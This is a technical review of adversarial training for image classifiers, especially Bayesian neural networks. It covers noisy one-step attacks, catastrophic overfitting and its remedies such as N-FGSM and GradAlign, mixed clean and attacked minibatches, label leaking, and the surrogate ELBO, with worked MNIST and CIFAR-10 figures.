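The term $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$ penalises the slope of the loss, and $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\,\hat g^\top H \hat g$ penalises its curvature along the attack direction. Only the last term, which contains the trace, comes from the noise. The trace is the sum of the curvatures along any full set of perpendicular directions, so the noise weights all directions equally, including those that no gradient attack would choose.

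Christopher Bishop's *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995) covers training with noise and no attack. It shows that small input noise acts as a Tikhonov penalty, a classical penalty on functions that vary too fast. For squared error, the curvature of the loss has one part that depends on the squared slope of the network's output and another that depends on the output's own curvature multiplied by the prediction error. Near the best fit the errors average out, which leaves the penalty on the squared slope, so the noise favours networks whose output changes slowly as the input changes.

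### The logistic example with noise

The logistic classifier from the first section has weights $w = (1.2, 1.6)$ of length 2, and the one-step attack lowers its margin from 3 to 1, where the loss is 0.31. Adding noise $\eta$ with $\sigma = 0.5$ then shifts the margin by $w \cdot \eta$, which is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $0.5 \times 2 = 1$. In 16% of draws, the margin falls below zero and the classifier misclassifies the noisy input.

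The noise raises the margin as often as it lowers it, but the expected loss still increases to about 0.41, because the loss curves upwards. Moving the margin from 1 to 0 adds 0.38 to the loss, while moving it from 1 to 2 removes only 0.19. The curvature term gives nearly the same answer. For a logistic classifier that assigns the true label a probability $p$,

$$\mathrm{tr}\, H = p(1-p)\,\|w\|_2^2.$$

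At the attacked point $p = 0.73$, so the trace is 0.79, and half of it times $\sigma^2$ adds 0.10 to the original 0.31.

The noise term fades for confident predictions because of the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ but only 0.01 when $p = 0.99$. The same noise adds only 0.004 to the expected loss at a margin of 5, and also at −5, where the classifier is confidently wrong. In contrast, a gradient step that moves the margin from −5 to −7 adds about 2 to the loss. So the noise mostly affects inputs with $p$ near 0.5, while the gradient step also raises the loss on confident errors. The step also makes the noise more effective, since it moves a confidently classified input towards the decision boundary. In the example, $p(1-p)$ is more than four times as large at the attacked point as at the clean one.

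### Where the expansion fails

The approximation above was accurate because it was expanded around the attacked point and only had to cover the noise. When expanded around the clean input at margin 3, the full formula predicts an expected loss of 0.26 instead of 0.41, because a second-order expansion treats the curvature as constant, while the curvature grows as the attack approaches the decision boundary. For any step size, the expected loss equals the average loss over a Gaussian centred on the noiseless attack.

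Another difficulty is that the networks of Arce and colleagues use ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise. The scores of such a network are linear in the input, except at kinks where a neuron switches on or off. Between the kinks, all the curvature of the loss comes from the softmax. With two classes, this curvature lies entirely along the gradient, so the two curvature terms combine into $\tfrac12(\varepsilon^2 + \sigma^2)\,\hat g^\top H \hat g$. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the noise would increase the combined term by only 1%. With ten classes, at most nine of the 784 directions have any curvature.

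But the Hessian at a single point does not capture the kinks where a ReLU network's linear pieces meet. Noise that crosses many kinks also penalises the changes of slope there, so the formula probably understates the effect of noise on such a network. The number of kinks crossed depends on how far the noise moves the input.

### How far the noise moves the input

The mean squared length of the perturbation is $\varepsilon^2 + \sigma^2 d$, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates, so its typical length is

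$$\sqrt{\varepsilon^2 + \sigma^2 d}.$$

For an MNIST image with $d = 784$ and a step of length 1, the noisy attack has a typical length of 1.72 when $\sigma = 0.05$ and 2.97 when $\sigma = 0.1$. The length varies little between draws because it combines hundreds of independent values. Almost every noisy attack at these settings therefore exceeds the $L_2$ budget of 1, and the formula does not project it back. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, the lengths are 2.95 and 5.63, so a $\sigma$ that is mild for one dataset may be large for another.

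These perturbations are much less harmful than gradient attacks of the same length. The noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ along the gradient, however many pixels there are, and on average only 1/784 of its squared length lies in that direction. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the attacked image moves about $1 \pm 0.1$ along the gradient and about 2.8 perpendicular to it. Training on noisy attacks of length 2.97 is therefore very different from training on worst-case attacks of up to that length.

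It is unclear whether the noise in the published experiments was a small addition to the gradient step or most of the perturbation, because Arce and colleagues don't give the value of $\sigma$ in their paper or its supplement. They refer readers to a code repository for the full settings. They do state a step length of $\varepsilon = 1$ for MIX, their mixture of several attack types, and they test on MNIST with budgets that extend beyond 2. A noise scale of 0.06 would be enough to bring the typical training perturbation to a length of 2.

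Noise could also be concentrated in the directions that attacks affect most. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, using a conventional network trained on Fashion-MNIST. They measured how attacks changed the second layer's outputs, added Gaussian noise to that layer with the same pattern of variances and correlations, and retrained the later layers on clean images. Under a strong gradient attack with a budget of 0.166, mean accuracy was 55% with this noise, 24% with equally strong noise that was the same in all directions, and 0% with no noise.

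Oddly, Preble and colleagues did about as well when they took the pattern from images with plain Gaussian noise instead of attacked images. At a budget of 0.18, accuracy was 33% with the pattern from noisy images and 25% with the pattern from attacked ones. The early layers apparently give isotropic input noise a useful shape, so such noise may be less wasteful than the length calculation suggests. However, Preble and colleagues did not combine it with a gradient step in training.

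### Noise before or after the gradient

A developer can also add the noise first and compute the gradient at the noisy input. In $L_2$ form, with $g(z)$ for the gradient at a point $z$, the attacked input is then

$$x' = x + \eta + \varepsilon\,\frac{g(x + \eta)}{\|g(x + \eta)\|_2}.$$

Both versions need one gradient for the attack, so they take the same amount of compute. The step raises the loss by about $\varepsilon\,\|g(x+\eta)\|_2$ when the noise comes first, and by about $\varepsilon\,\hat g \cdot g(x+\eta)$ when it comes afterwards. The second quantity is never larger than the first, because $\hat g$ has length 1. Adding noise first means the gradient is computed at the point where the step starts, whereas adding it afterwards moves the input to a point where the step may no longer increase the loss.

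In the logistic example, it makes no difference whether noise is added before or after the step, because the gradient has the same direction everywhere. The order matters most in networks whose gradient direction changes over short distances. If the gradient is uninformative exactly at the training image, noise added after the step cannot correct the step's direction. Noise added beforehand gives the attack a new starting point on every pass, so the gradient would have to be uninformative throughout the neighbourhood for the attack to keep failing. This difference matters for catastrophic overfitting, where the gradient at the training image stops being useful.

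### Catastrophic overfitting

Catastrophic overfitting can occur partway through a one-step training run that seems normal. Accuracy under multi-step attacks drops to almost zero, while accuracy under the one-step attack stays high or rises. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports this in a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one pass through the training data. When Pan repeated the training and saved the weights more often, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% within 100 minibatches, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

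Pan also measured the cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack, which is 1 if they agree and 0 if they are unrelated. It fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the one-step attack no longer pointed in a harmful direction and the network was in effect training on clean data. A weak PGD attack with three steps also failed to reveal the problem, since measured accuracy rose to 86%, but ten steps defeated the network. The training procedure itself caused this gradient masking.

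The collapse can happen because one-step attacks assume that the loss is roughly linear over the length of the step. Training should lower the slope, but a network can also lower its loss at the attacked point by bending the loss surface, so that the loss rises steeply near the clean input and drops again by the end of the step. Consistent with this, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) found in *Make Some Noise* that input gradients grew by several orders of magnitude after the collapse. The bending starts on a small scale before the collapse, when a few training attacks already lower the loss instead of raising it, according to *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025). Penalising these abnormal examples can prevent the collapse.

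Researchers still disagree about the cause of the collapse. Pan attributes it to a drift of the weights that barely changes the training loss. Moving in a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, but removed 69–77% of the accuracy under PGD. Minimising the training loss therefore does little to reverse the drift. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to react to a planted trigger. On this account, the network overfits to the pattern of the one-step perturbation. Randomness would then help by making that pattern less regular, but this is a conjecture, and neither account establishes why noise works.

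### Random starts, GradAlign and stronger noise

*Fast Is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) made one-step training practical by starting FGSM from a random point within the budget. The method, which de Jorge and colleagues call RS-FGSM, adds uniform noise between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ to each pixel, computes the gradient at the noisy image, takes the signed step and clips the total perturbation to the budget. de Jorge and colleagues compared it with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, testing against 50-step PGD with 10 restarts. Robust accuracy was 0% with plain FGSM and 46.1% with RS-FGSM. When they raised the training budget to 12/255 and still tested at 8/255, RS-FGSM also gave 0%.

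Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, had already observed such failures at larger budgets. They argued that the random start helps mainly because it shortens the clipped perturbation, and the loss is closer to linear over a shorter distance, rather than because of the randomness itself. If the signed step has size $\varepsilon$ and its direction does not depend on the noise, the typical length of an RS-FGSM perturbation is 0.82 times that of an FGSM perturbation.

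Their own remedy, GradAlign, works on the loss surface directly. It adds a penalty proportional to

$$1 - \cos\big(g(x),\, g(x + \eta)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is uniform noise within the budget. The penalty is zero when the gradients at the clean and noisy images point the same way, as they would if the loss were linear. To minimise it, the program must differentiate a quantity that already contains a derivative, which makes training about three times as expensive as with FGSM.

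Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier (2020), in *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks*, pointed out that plain FGSM only produces perturbations at the corners of the allowed box, since each pixel moves by exactly $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. To get more varied attacks, they added uniform noise of up to $\varepsilon$ before computing the gradient and did not clip the result, so the perturbation can exceed the budget. They used these attacks only in training.

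Schwinn and colleagues also warned that networks trained with one-step attacks often learn to hide their gradients. In their experiments, such networks resisted gradient-based attacks but had no robustness to a gradient-free one. They therefore judged each network by whichever of PGD and the gradient-free attack did more damage. They also put a layer before the network that adds Gaussian noise to each pixel, with a variance learned during training. They report that noisy one-step training came close to PGD training in robustness, and that the layer improved robustness further. The layer also makes the network random at test time, so an attacker has to average over its noise, as with a BNN.

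de Jorge and colleagues kept the unclipped form and used stronger noise. Their method, N-FGSM, draws uniform noise between $-2\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$ and takes a signed step of size $\varepsilon$ from the noisy image, so a pixel can end up as much as $3\varepsilon$ from its original value. They treat the noise as data augmentation that happens before the attack, and argue that clipping around the clean image would cancel much of the gradient step. When they put the clipping back, robustness dropped considerably, and more so with stronger noise.

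Experiments with N-FGSM show that noise can prevent catastrophic overfitting without shortening the perturbation. By the same calculation as for RS-FGSM, N-FGSM's perturbations are typically 1.53 times as long as those of plain FGSM, yet training remains stable. The longer gradient step does not explain this stability, because without noise every longer step that de Jorge and colleagues tried gave a robust accuracy of zero. The noise also has to be large enough for the step. With noise of up to $\varepsilon$, a step of $1.25\varepsilon$ gave 49.7% robust accuracy, but a step of $1.5\varepsilon$ caused a collapse. Shortening may still partly explain why the clipped random start works at small budgets.

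The next table gives robust accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 for networks trained and tested at the same $L_\infty$ budget. The test is AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, including one that uses no gradients.

| Training method | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 79.0 | 66.0 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GradAlign | 79.1 | 65.7 | 54.0 | 44.1 | 28.7 | 18.4 |
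| N-FGSM | 79.0 | 66.1 | 53.9 | 44.4 | 30.5 | 19.0 |

In these experiments, the noise makes no measurable difference up to 6/255, where plain FGSM training does not collapse. From 8/255 onwards, plain FGSM training does collapse, and adding noise prevents the collapse. The results also resolve the worry about hidden gradients for N-FGSM, since AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't use gradients.

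The noise modestly lowers accuracy on clean images. At 8/255, clean accuracy was 80.6% for N-FGSM, 81.9% for GradAlign and 84.1% for RS-FGSM. The noise also doesn't prevent ordinary overfitting. With a longer training schedule, N-FGSM's robust accuracy under PGD peaked at 48.5% and fell to 36.6% by the end. Noise without a gradient step gave no significant robustness to larger attacks, so it cannot replace the attack.

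Why the noise stabilises training remains uncertain. De Jorge and colleagues plotted the loss surface after training and found it smooth for N-FGSM and GradAlign, but distorted for FGSM and RS-FGSM. They suggest that strong noise implicitly smooths the loss, and cite Bishop's result in support. The plots are consistent with the curvature penalty derived above, but the smooth surface could be either the reason training avoided the collapse or a result of avoiding it.

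More recent work has kept noise as a standard remedy while improving on these methods. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, lists randomisation as one of the main families of fixes, alongside adaptive step sizes. Pan compares over 20 training methods at a budget of 8/255. The scores come from a 2026 benchmark that uses validation images to select the best checkpoint of each run. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, GradAlign scored 48.0%, N-FGSM 47.8%, RS-FGSM 43.1% and plain FGSM 37.3%. The plain FGSM score is above zero because the benchmark can select a checkpoint from before the collapse. RS-FGSM also varied more between runs than N-FGSM, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points compared with 0.4.

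Several newer one-step methods scored between 49% and 50%. Pan's method, which resets the weights to their running average when validation robustness drops, reached 50.5%, about the same as PGD training with averaged weights. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, N-FGSM scored 18.8% and GradAlign 17.9%, against 20.5% for Pan's method. N-FGSM is thus still reliable and takes little compute, but it is no longer the most robust choice.

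All these results concern conventional networks, and nearly all use $L_\infty$ budgets. De Jorge and colleagues also observed catastrophic overfitting under $L_2$ attacks, but usually only at budgets much larger than researchers normally test. N-FGSM prevented it under these attacks. Preventing this collapse is therefore probably not the main benefit of the $L_2$ noise that Arce and colleagues use. They also add the noise after computing the gradient, so it cannot correct a bad attack direction. The closest evidence on randomness at that stage comes from a baseline in which de Jorge and colleagues multiplied the finished RS-FGSM perturbation by random factors between 0 and 1. This avoided the collapse at every budget they tested, but it shortens the perturbation, whereas added Gaussian noise lengthens it.

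### Noise in the attack and noise in the weights

A BNN trained by sampling already sees varied attacks when $\sigma = 0$, because each newly drawn weight setting has its own attack direction. The expected loss is then an average over both sources of randomness:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q_\psi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[\ell_\theta(x + \varepsilon \hat g_\theta + \eta,\, y)\big].$$

Sampling the weights changes the direction of the gradient step but keeps its length at $\varepsilon$, so the attack stays within the budget and always points in a direction that is harmful to some plausible network. In the formulation of Arce and colleagues, the same network produces the attack and trains on it, so the variation does not weaken the attack. Gaussian noise, however, mostly moves the input in directions that are harmless to the sampled network, and takes it outside the budget.

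Sampled weights also disturb the network's internal signals directly. If a first-layer neuron has input weights $w_j$ with standard deviations $s_j$, sampling them adds variance $\sum_j s_j^2 x_j^2$ to its total input, whereas pixel noise adds variance $\sigma^2 \sum_j w_j^2$. Black pixels, where $x_j = 0$, add nothing to the first sum but are included in the second. Much of an MNIST image is black background, so pixel noise trains the network to tolerate changes there that random first-layer weights would never produce. The network also learns the size of the weight noise, while the developer fixes $\sigma$.

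Separating the effect of attack noise from that of weight sampling would require training a fixed-weight network and a sampled-weight network, each with and without noise in the attack. None of these studies trained all four combinations. De Jorge and colleagues varied the noise in fixed-weight networks. Arce and colleagues compared training on noisy and noiseless attacks and found that the noisy ones gave much more protection, but they did not train a fixed-weight network on the noisy attack. They say that their underlying model is always a BNN. If so, the comparison isolates the effect of the noise. However, their supplement describes the noiseless baseline on CIFAR-10 as "point-estimate" training. If that baseline had fixed weights, the CIFAR-10 comparison changed both the weights and the attack noise.

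In Pan's results, the running average of the weights kept a PGD accuracy of 44–46% while the current weights collapsed. This does not show that a BNN's averaging protects against catastrophic overfitting, because the running average combines weights from successive training steps into one network, whereas a BNN averages the predictions of many networks drawn from the current $q_\psi$. If the centre of that distribution drifts, all its samples drift with it.

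## What happens when clean and attacked examples are mixed in each minibatch?

When Arce and colleagues left half of each minibatch unattacked, their BNN became more accurate on both clean and attacked MNIST digits. Usually, more clean training data raises clean accuracy but lowers robust accuracy. Training only on attacked examples left the network misclassifying some digits even without an attack, and those digits probably account for most of the gain under attack. Splitting the batch also optimises a stricter objective than the exact Bayesian model does, one that rewards robustness much more strongly.

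### From mixed batches to all-attacked training

The first one-step adversarial training already used a mixture. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the loss on each clean example and the loss on its attacked copy:

$$\alpha\, \ell_\theta(x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, \ell_\theta\big(x + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(g),\, y\big).$$

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) weighted the clean and adversarial losses equally ($\alpha = 0.5$) and tried no other value, because the first guess worked well enough. The aim was to reduce ordinary test error as well as defend the network. On MNIST, clean error fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to 0.78% with a larger network. Error under FGSM with a budget of 0.25 fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Researchers still use the equal weighting, for example in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), which trains small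 toy networks this way.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied the idea to ImageNet. In each minibatch of 32 images they replaced 16 with attacked versions, so each image appeared only once, either clean or attacked. They gave the attacked images a weight of 0.3 in the loss, so the clean half made up 77% of the total weight. Clean accuracy fell only from 78.4% to 77.6%. Under a one-step attack that moved each pixel by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels, accuracy rose from 29.5% to 73.9%. Under a multi-step attack with the same budget, accuracy was 1.5%, hardly better than the 0.7% of an undefended network.

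Kurakin and colleagues mixed the batches partly because of batch normalisation, a layer that rescales a network's internal signals using their mean and variance over the current minibatch. They found that training at this scale only worked well if each batch contained both kinds of image. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Training at Scale* (2019), Cihang Xie and Alan Yuille later found that their ImageNet networks became much more robust when they removed the clean images from training. They suggested that clean and attacked images have different statistics, so a single set of normalisation statistics suits neither. Keeping separate statistics for each kind made training on the mixture much more effective. The MNIST network of Arce and colleagues, as they describe it, has no normalisation layers, so it avoids this conflict.

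Other researchers trained only on attacked examples. *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation* (2018) credits Nøkland (2015) with an early version of this approach. According to Kurakin and colleagues, Huang and colleagues (2015) also attacked whole minibatches, and this did not reduce clean accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. All-attacked training became standard with the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues, which has no separate term for the clean input. The clean input is one of the points within the attack budget, so the worst-case loss is at least as high as the clean loss. A network that fits the worst case therefore fits the clean example too, but a network that cannot fit the worst case everywhere may lose some clean accuracy.

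### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues found a side effect of one-step training, which they call label leaking. When they trained and tested a network with FGSM, it classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones. FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient, and the resulting perturbation is so simple and predictable that the network can learn to recognise it and infer the label. Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an attacked image made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding one made without it.

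They re-examined the MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at a budget of 0.3. The effect had gone unnoticed because the attack caused many more errors than the leak prevented. In their ImageNet experiments, the effect disappeared with a multi-step attack or an attack that did not use the true label. They therefore recommended replacing the true label in the attack with the network's prediction or with a class to which the network assigns low probability.

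*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack doesn't use the true label, and treats it as a natural result of one-step training. For some small attack budgets, the gradients at clean and attacked images became slightly negatively correlated. A step along the gradient at the clean image then lowers the loss instead of raising it. Tramer, Kurakin and colleagues similarly found in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that one-step training can end in a degenerate solution, where small bends in the loss surface near the training points send the attack in the wrong direction. Catastrophic overfitting involves the same kind of bending. Including clean examples in each batch doesn't prevent the problem, since half of the images in Kurakin and colleagues' batches were clean and their network still had almost no resistance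 to multi-step attacks.

Noise should make label leaking harder because it makes the perturbation less predictable. Leaking would tend to make accuracy higher under attack than on clean digits, and the results of Arce and colleagues show no sign of this. Their network trained only on noisy one-step attacks classified 84% of clean digits correctly and 72% under a one-step attack without noise.

### The usual trade-off

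The clean share $\rho$ matters most where clean examples of one class overlap with attacked examples of another. Suppose that clean 7s and attacked 1s are equally common at some point in image space, and that no other training examples reach it. The best-fitting prediction there gives the label 7 a probability of $\rho$. No value of $\rho$ makes the network classify both correctly. At $\rho = 0$ it always predicts 1 there, so it misclassifies the clean 7s, and at $\rho = 1$ it always predicts 7, so the attacks on 1s succeed.

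*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarises two other explanations. Tsipras and colleagues showed that accuracy and robustness conflict under certain data distributions. Ilyas and colleagues attributed the conflict to features that predict the label well on clean images but can be changed by a small perturbation. A network that ignores these features becomes more robust but loses information that helps it classify clean images.

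Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, compared ordinary and adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training gave 95.1% accuracy on clean examples and 0% under PGD at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. PGD training at that budget, with every example attacked, gave 84.1% and 43.1%. Drawing the training budget at random, instead of fixing it at 8/255, raised clean accuracy to 87.6% and lowered PGD accuracy to 39.2%.

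Stronger attacks during training can also reduce clean accuracy more than they improve robustness. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) compares two versions of an adversarial training method on CIFAR-10, one of which switches to a larger perturbation budget, such as 10/255, partway through training. The switch lowered clean accuracy from 82.1% to 77.6% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 50.7% to 50.9%.

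Hou and Liu also varied the share of clean examples. Their network takes the attack budget as an extra input, and they split the attacked examples evenly among four budgets. The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10, with PGD at 8/255. WideResNet-28-10 is the larger of the two networks.

| Clean share | ResNet-18: clean | ResNet-18: PGD | WideResNet-28-10: clean | WideResNet-28-10: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
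| 0.20 | 92.1 | 43.5 | 94.2 | 48.3 |
| 0.33 | 92.8 | 44.9 | 94.6 | 46.6 |
| 0.43 | 93.9 | 45.2 | 94.4 | 45.4 |
| 0.50 | 93.6 | 44.2 | 94.9 | 43.7 |

The larger network shows the usual trade-off, gaining only 0.7 points of clean accuracy while losing 4.6 points of robustness. In the smaller network, both accuracies rose until the clean share reached 0.43, though the differences were slight. So a higher clean share doesn't always reduce robustness. Unlike ordinary networks, these also had the advantage of information about whether each test input was clean or attacked, so they did not have to use the same decision rule for both.

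TRADES, a widely used method by Zhang and colleagues (2019), handles the balance without mixing. According to *SORA*, the network learns the labels from clean examples only, and a penalty discourages it from making different predictions for a clean input and an attacked copy. The developer sets the balance by choosing the size of the penalty.

### Half-clean batches on MNIST

Arce and colleagues tested mixing clean and attacked examples with a small convolutional BNN. Its two blocks have 16 and 32 filters of 3 × 3 pixels, and each block ends with ReLU neurons and average pooling, which shrinks the image by averaging neighbouring values. A final layer produces the scores for the ten digits. They trained the network with mean-field variational inference and attacked it with full knowledge of the model, using an $L_2$ budget of 2.

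They call the model trained only on noisy one-step attacks OS, and the model trained on half-clean minibatches OS50. Their supplement allows the clean half to carry Gaussian noise too, so "clean" here means unattacked but not necessarily unchanged. The test attacks were a single gradient step, 50-step PGD, an attack on the entropy of the prediction, and PGD+, the attack by Feng and colleagues, here with 25 steps in each of its two stages. The accuracies were:

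| Model | Clean | One step | 50-step PGD | PGD+ | Entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| OS50 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

OS50 did better in every column. But a network that misclassifies a clean digit will usually misclassify the attacked version too, so clean accuracy limits robust accuracy. It is fairer to compare the networks only on the digits that each got right without an attack. Assuming attacks rarely correct a wrong answer, OS still classified 69% of these digits correctly under 50-step PGD ($0.58/0.84$), and OS50 classified 70% correctly ($0.67/0.96$). Under the one-step attack, the shares were 86% for OS and 84% for OS50.

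If OS had reached a clean accuracy of 0.96 with its own survival rate of 69%, its accuracy under PGD would have been 0.66. So recovered clean accuracy can account for about eight of the nine points that OS50 gained. The digits that OS50 recovered are probably harder than average, and therefore likely easier to attack. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified data model, in which training on more hard examples raises clean accuracy on hard test inputs but lowers robust accuracy on them. OS50 could therefore be slightly more robust than OS on the easier digits, even though their overall survival rates are equal.

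The nine-point gain is also uncertain. The standard deviations under PGD were 0.01 for OS and 0.06 for OS50, but Arce and colleagues calculated them over three test sets, so they may not reflect variation between training runs. In a supplementary experiment with MIX, their mixture of several attack types, the standard deviation under PGD at the same budget was 0.27. The gain in clean accuracy is better supported because it also appeared with a learned attacker, where making half of each batch clean raised clean accuracy from 0.59 to 0.96.

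OS lost a surprisingly large amount of clean accuracy. Huang and colleagues saw no such loss on MNIST with all-attacked batches, and even the undefended BNN of Arce and colleagues reached only 0.96, while the BNNs of Feng and colleagues exceeded 0.99. Arce and colleagues' training may have fitted the digits poorly. In their supplementary experiment with MIX, drawing 50 attacks per example at each step instead of one raised clean accuracy from 0.93 to 0.99 and accuracy under PGD from 0.67 to 0.83. They conclude that noisy gradients are the main obstacle in training. Clean examples probably give steadier gradients than randomly attacked ones, which would help explain why mixing improved both accuracies. However, half-clean batches don't guarantee high clean accuracy, since the deterministic baseline also used them and reached only 0.87.

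### What the split batch optimises

In the Bayesian model of Arce and colleagues, the attack distribution for OS50 is itself a mixture. With probability $\rho$ the input stays clean, and with probability $1-\rho$ it receives an attack $x'$. The model treats each label as the product of one of these two cases, without knowing which. The likelihood of the label is therefore the average of the probabilities in the two cases:

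$$r_\theta(y \mid x) = \rho\, p(y \mid x, \theta) + (1-\rho)\, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[p(y \mid x', \theta)\big].$$

The exact cost of an example is $-\log r_\theta(y \mid x)$. A split batch instead computes an ordinary loss for each example, clean or attacked, and adds these losses up. If the program chooses at random which examples to attack, the expected cost of an example is

$$-\rho \log p(y \mid x, \theta) - (1-\rho)\, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\log p(y \mid x', \theta)\big].$$

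The exact ELBO averages the probabilities and then takes the logarithm, whereas the split batch takes the logarithms first. Arce and colleagues call the resulting objective the surrogate ELBO. By Jensen's inequality, it never exceeds the exact ELBO, so its loss is never lower than the exact loss.

Suppose a network gives the true label a probability of 0.99 on the clean input and 0.01 on the attacked one, with $\rho = 0.5$. The exact version uses the arithmetic mean of the two, 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.69. The split batch in effect uses their geometric mean, $\sqrt{0.99 \times 0.01} \approx 0.10$, which gives a loss of 2.31.

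The difference grows as the attack becomes more successful. If the attacked probability falls to 0.0001, the split-batch loss doubles to 4.61, while the exact loss hardly changes. Once the network fits the clean input perfectly, the exact loss cannot exceed $-\log \rho$, which is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ for a half-clean mixture. Under the exact model, a network that is right on the clean input but wrong on the attacked one can account for the label well enough, because the input may not have been attacked.

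This also affects what the network learns from each example. The exact gradient weights the clean and attacked losses in proportion to the probabilities they contribute to the average. If those probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the attacked input gets 1% of the weight, compared with 50% in the split batch. The exact objective therefore gives almost no weight to an attack that succeeds completely, which is where the network most needs to improve. The surrogate is easier to compute and is also a better objective for training a robust network.

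Arce and colleagues compared the surrogate with a tighter objective, which averages the probabilities over $K$ sampled attacks before taking the logarithm and approaches the exact objective as $K$ grows. They used MIX, which leaves 40% of the examples unattacked. With $K = 50$, accuracy under PGD was 0.83 for the surrogate and 0.74 for the tighter objective. That fits the argument above, but the standard deviations, 0.14 and 0.09, were at least as large as the gap. With $K = 1$ the two objectives are identical, yet the accuracies were 0.67 and 0.71, so a difference of a few points can arise by chance.

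The surrogate changes the meaning of the result. Arce and colleagues prove that, without restrictions on the family $q_\psi$, the surrogate's best solution is a Gibbs posterior, a distribution proportional to the prior multiplied by $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the total training loss averaged over the attacks. Statisticians accept this as a generalised form of Bayesian inference, but it differs from the posterior of the model that Arce and colleagues start from.

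### Counting the data twice

A developer might prefer to keep every clean example and add an attacked copy, instead of replacing half the batch. In a BNN, this changes the posterior unless the clean and attacked versions share the weight of one example. The likelihood has one factor per observed label, so two versions at full weight contribute $p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(y \mid x', \theta)$, as if someone had observed the label twice independently. Over the whole dataset, this counts $N$ labels as $2N$.

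The extra factors make the posterior too narrow. If the data outweigh the prior and the posterior is roughly Gaussian, counting every observation twice halves the posterior variance and reduces the standard deviations by about 29%. The weight samples then vary less than they should, and the BNN understates its uncertainty. Doubling the data term also gives the same optimum as halving the KL term, so it resembles the deliberate scaling in Liu and colleagues' Adv-BNN.

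Giving the copies weights of $\rho$ and $1-\rho$ solves the problem because the weights add up to one. Goodfellow and colleagues already use a weighted sum of this form. Doubling the loss in their conventional network would have changed little except the size of the training steps, but the size of the loss matters in a BNN because training balances it against the KL term.

With the correct loss weights, training on both a clean and an attacked copy of every example has the same expected objective as attacking half the batch and leaving the other half clean. Using both copies gives less noisy gradients but takes more computation. For 32 examples and a one-step attack, the split batch needs 16 gradient computations for the attacks and 32 for training, 48 in total. Using both copies needs 32 for the attacks and 64 for training, 96 in total.

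### Which clean share is best?

Arce and colleagues trained BNNs on attacked examples with clean shares of only 0, 0.4 and 0.5. The share of 0.4 belongs to MIX, which also uses other types of attack, so comparing it with OS50 can't isolate the effect of the share. The noisy one-step attack was therefore tested on its own only at 0 and 0.5, and the best share could lie anywhere between them or above 0.5. A share of 0.1 or 0.2 might recover most of the clean accuracy while leaving more of the batch for attacks. Hou and Liu's results suggest that the best share depends on network size, but they come from conventional networks trained with a known attack budget.

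## In what other ways can the training attack be randomised?

A developer can also randomise the attack's size or objective, or draw the whole perturbation from a distribution that favours high losses. Four published methods use nearly the same distribution, in which the probability of a perturbation grows exponentially with the loss it causes. They differ in how they sample from it and in whether they train a BNN or a point estimate (a network with a single setting of its weights). Several of the trained networks resist attacks better than undefended ones, but none of these experiments shows that the randomness is the reason.

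### Random attack sizes

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, trained BNNs against attacks whose size is random but whose direction is always the worst possible. They replace the usual probability of the label with

$$\mathbb{E}_{r \sim p(r)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le r} p(y \mid x + \delta, \theta)\Big],$$

where $r$ is the random size. For each size, the formula takes the lowest probability that any allowed perturbation can give to the true label, and then it averages over the sizes.

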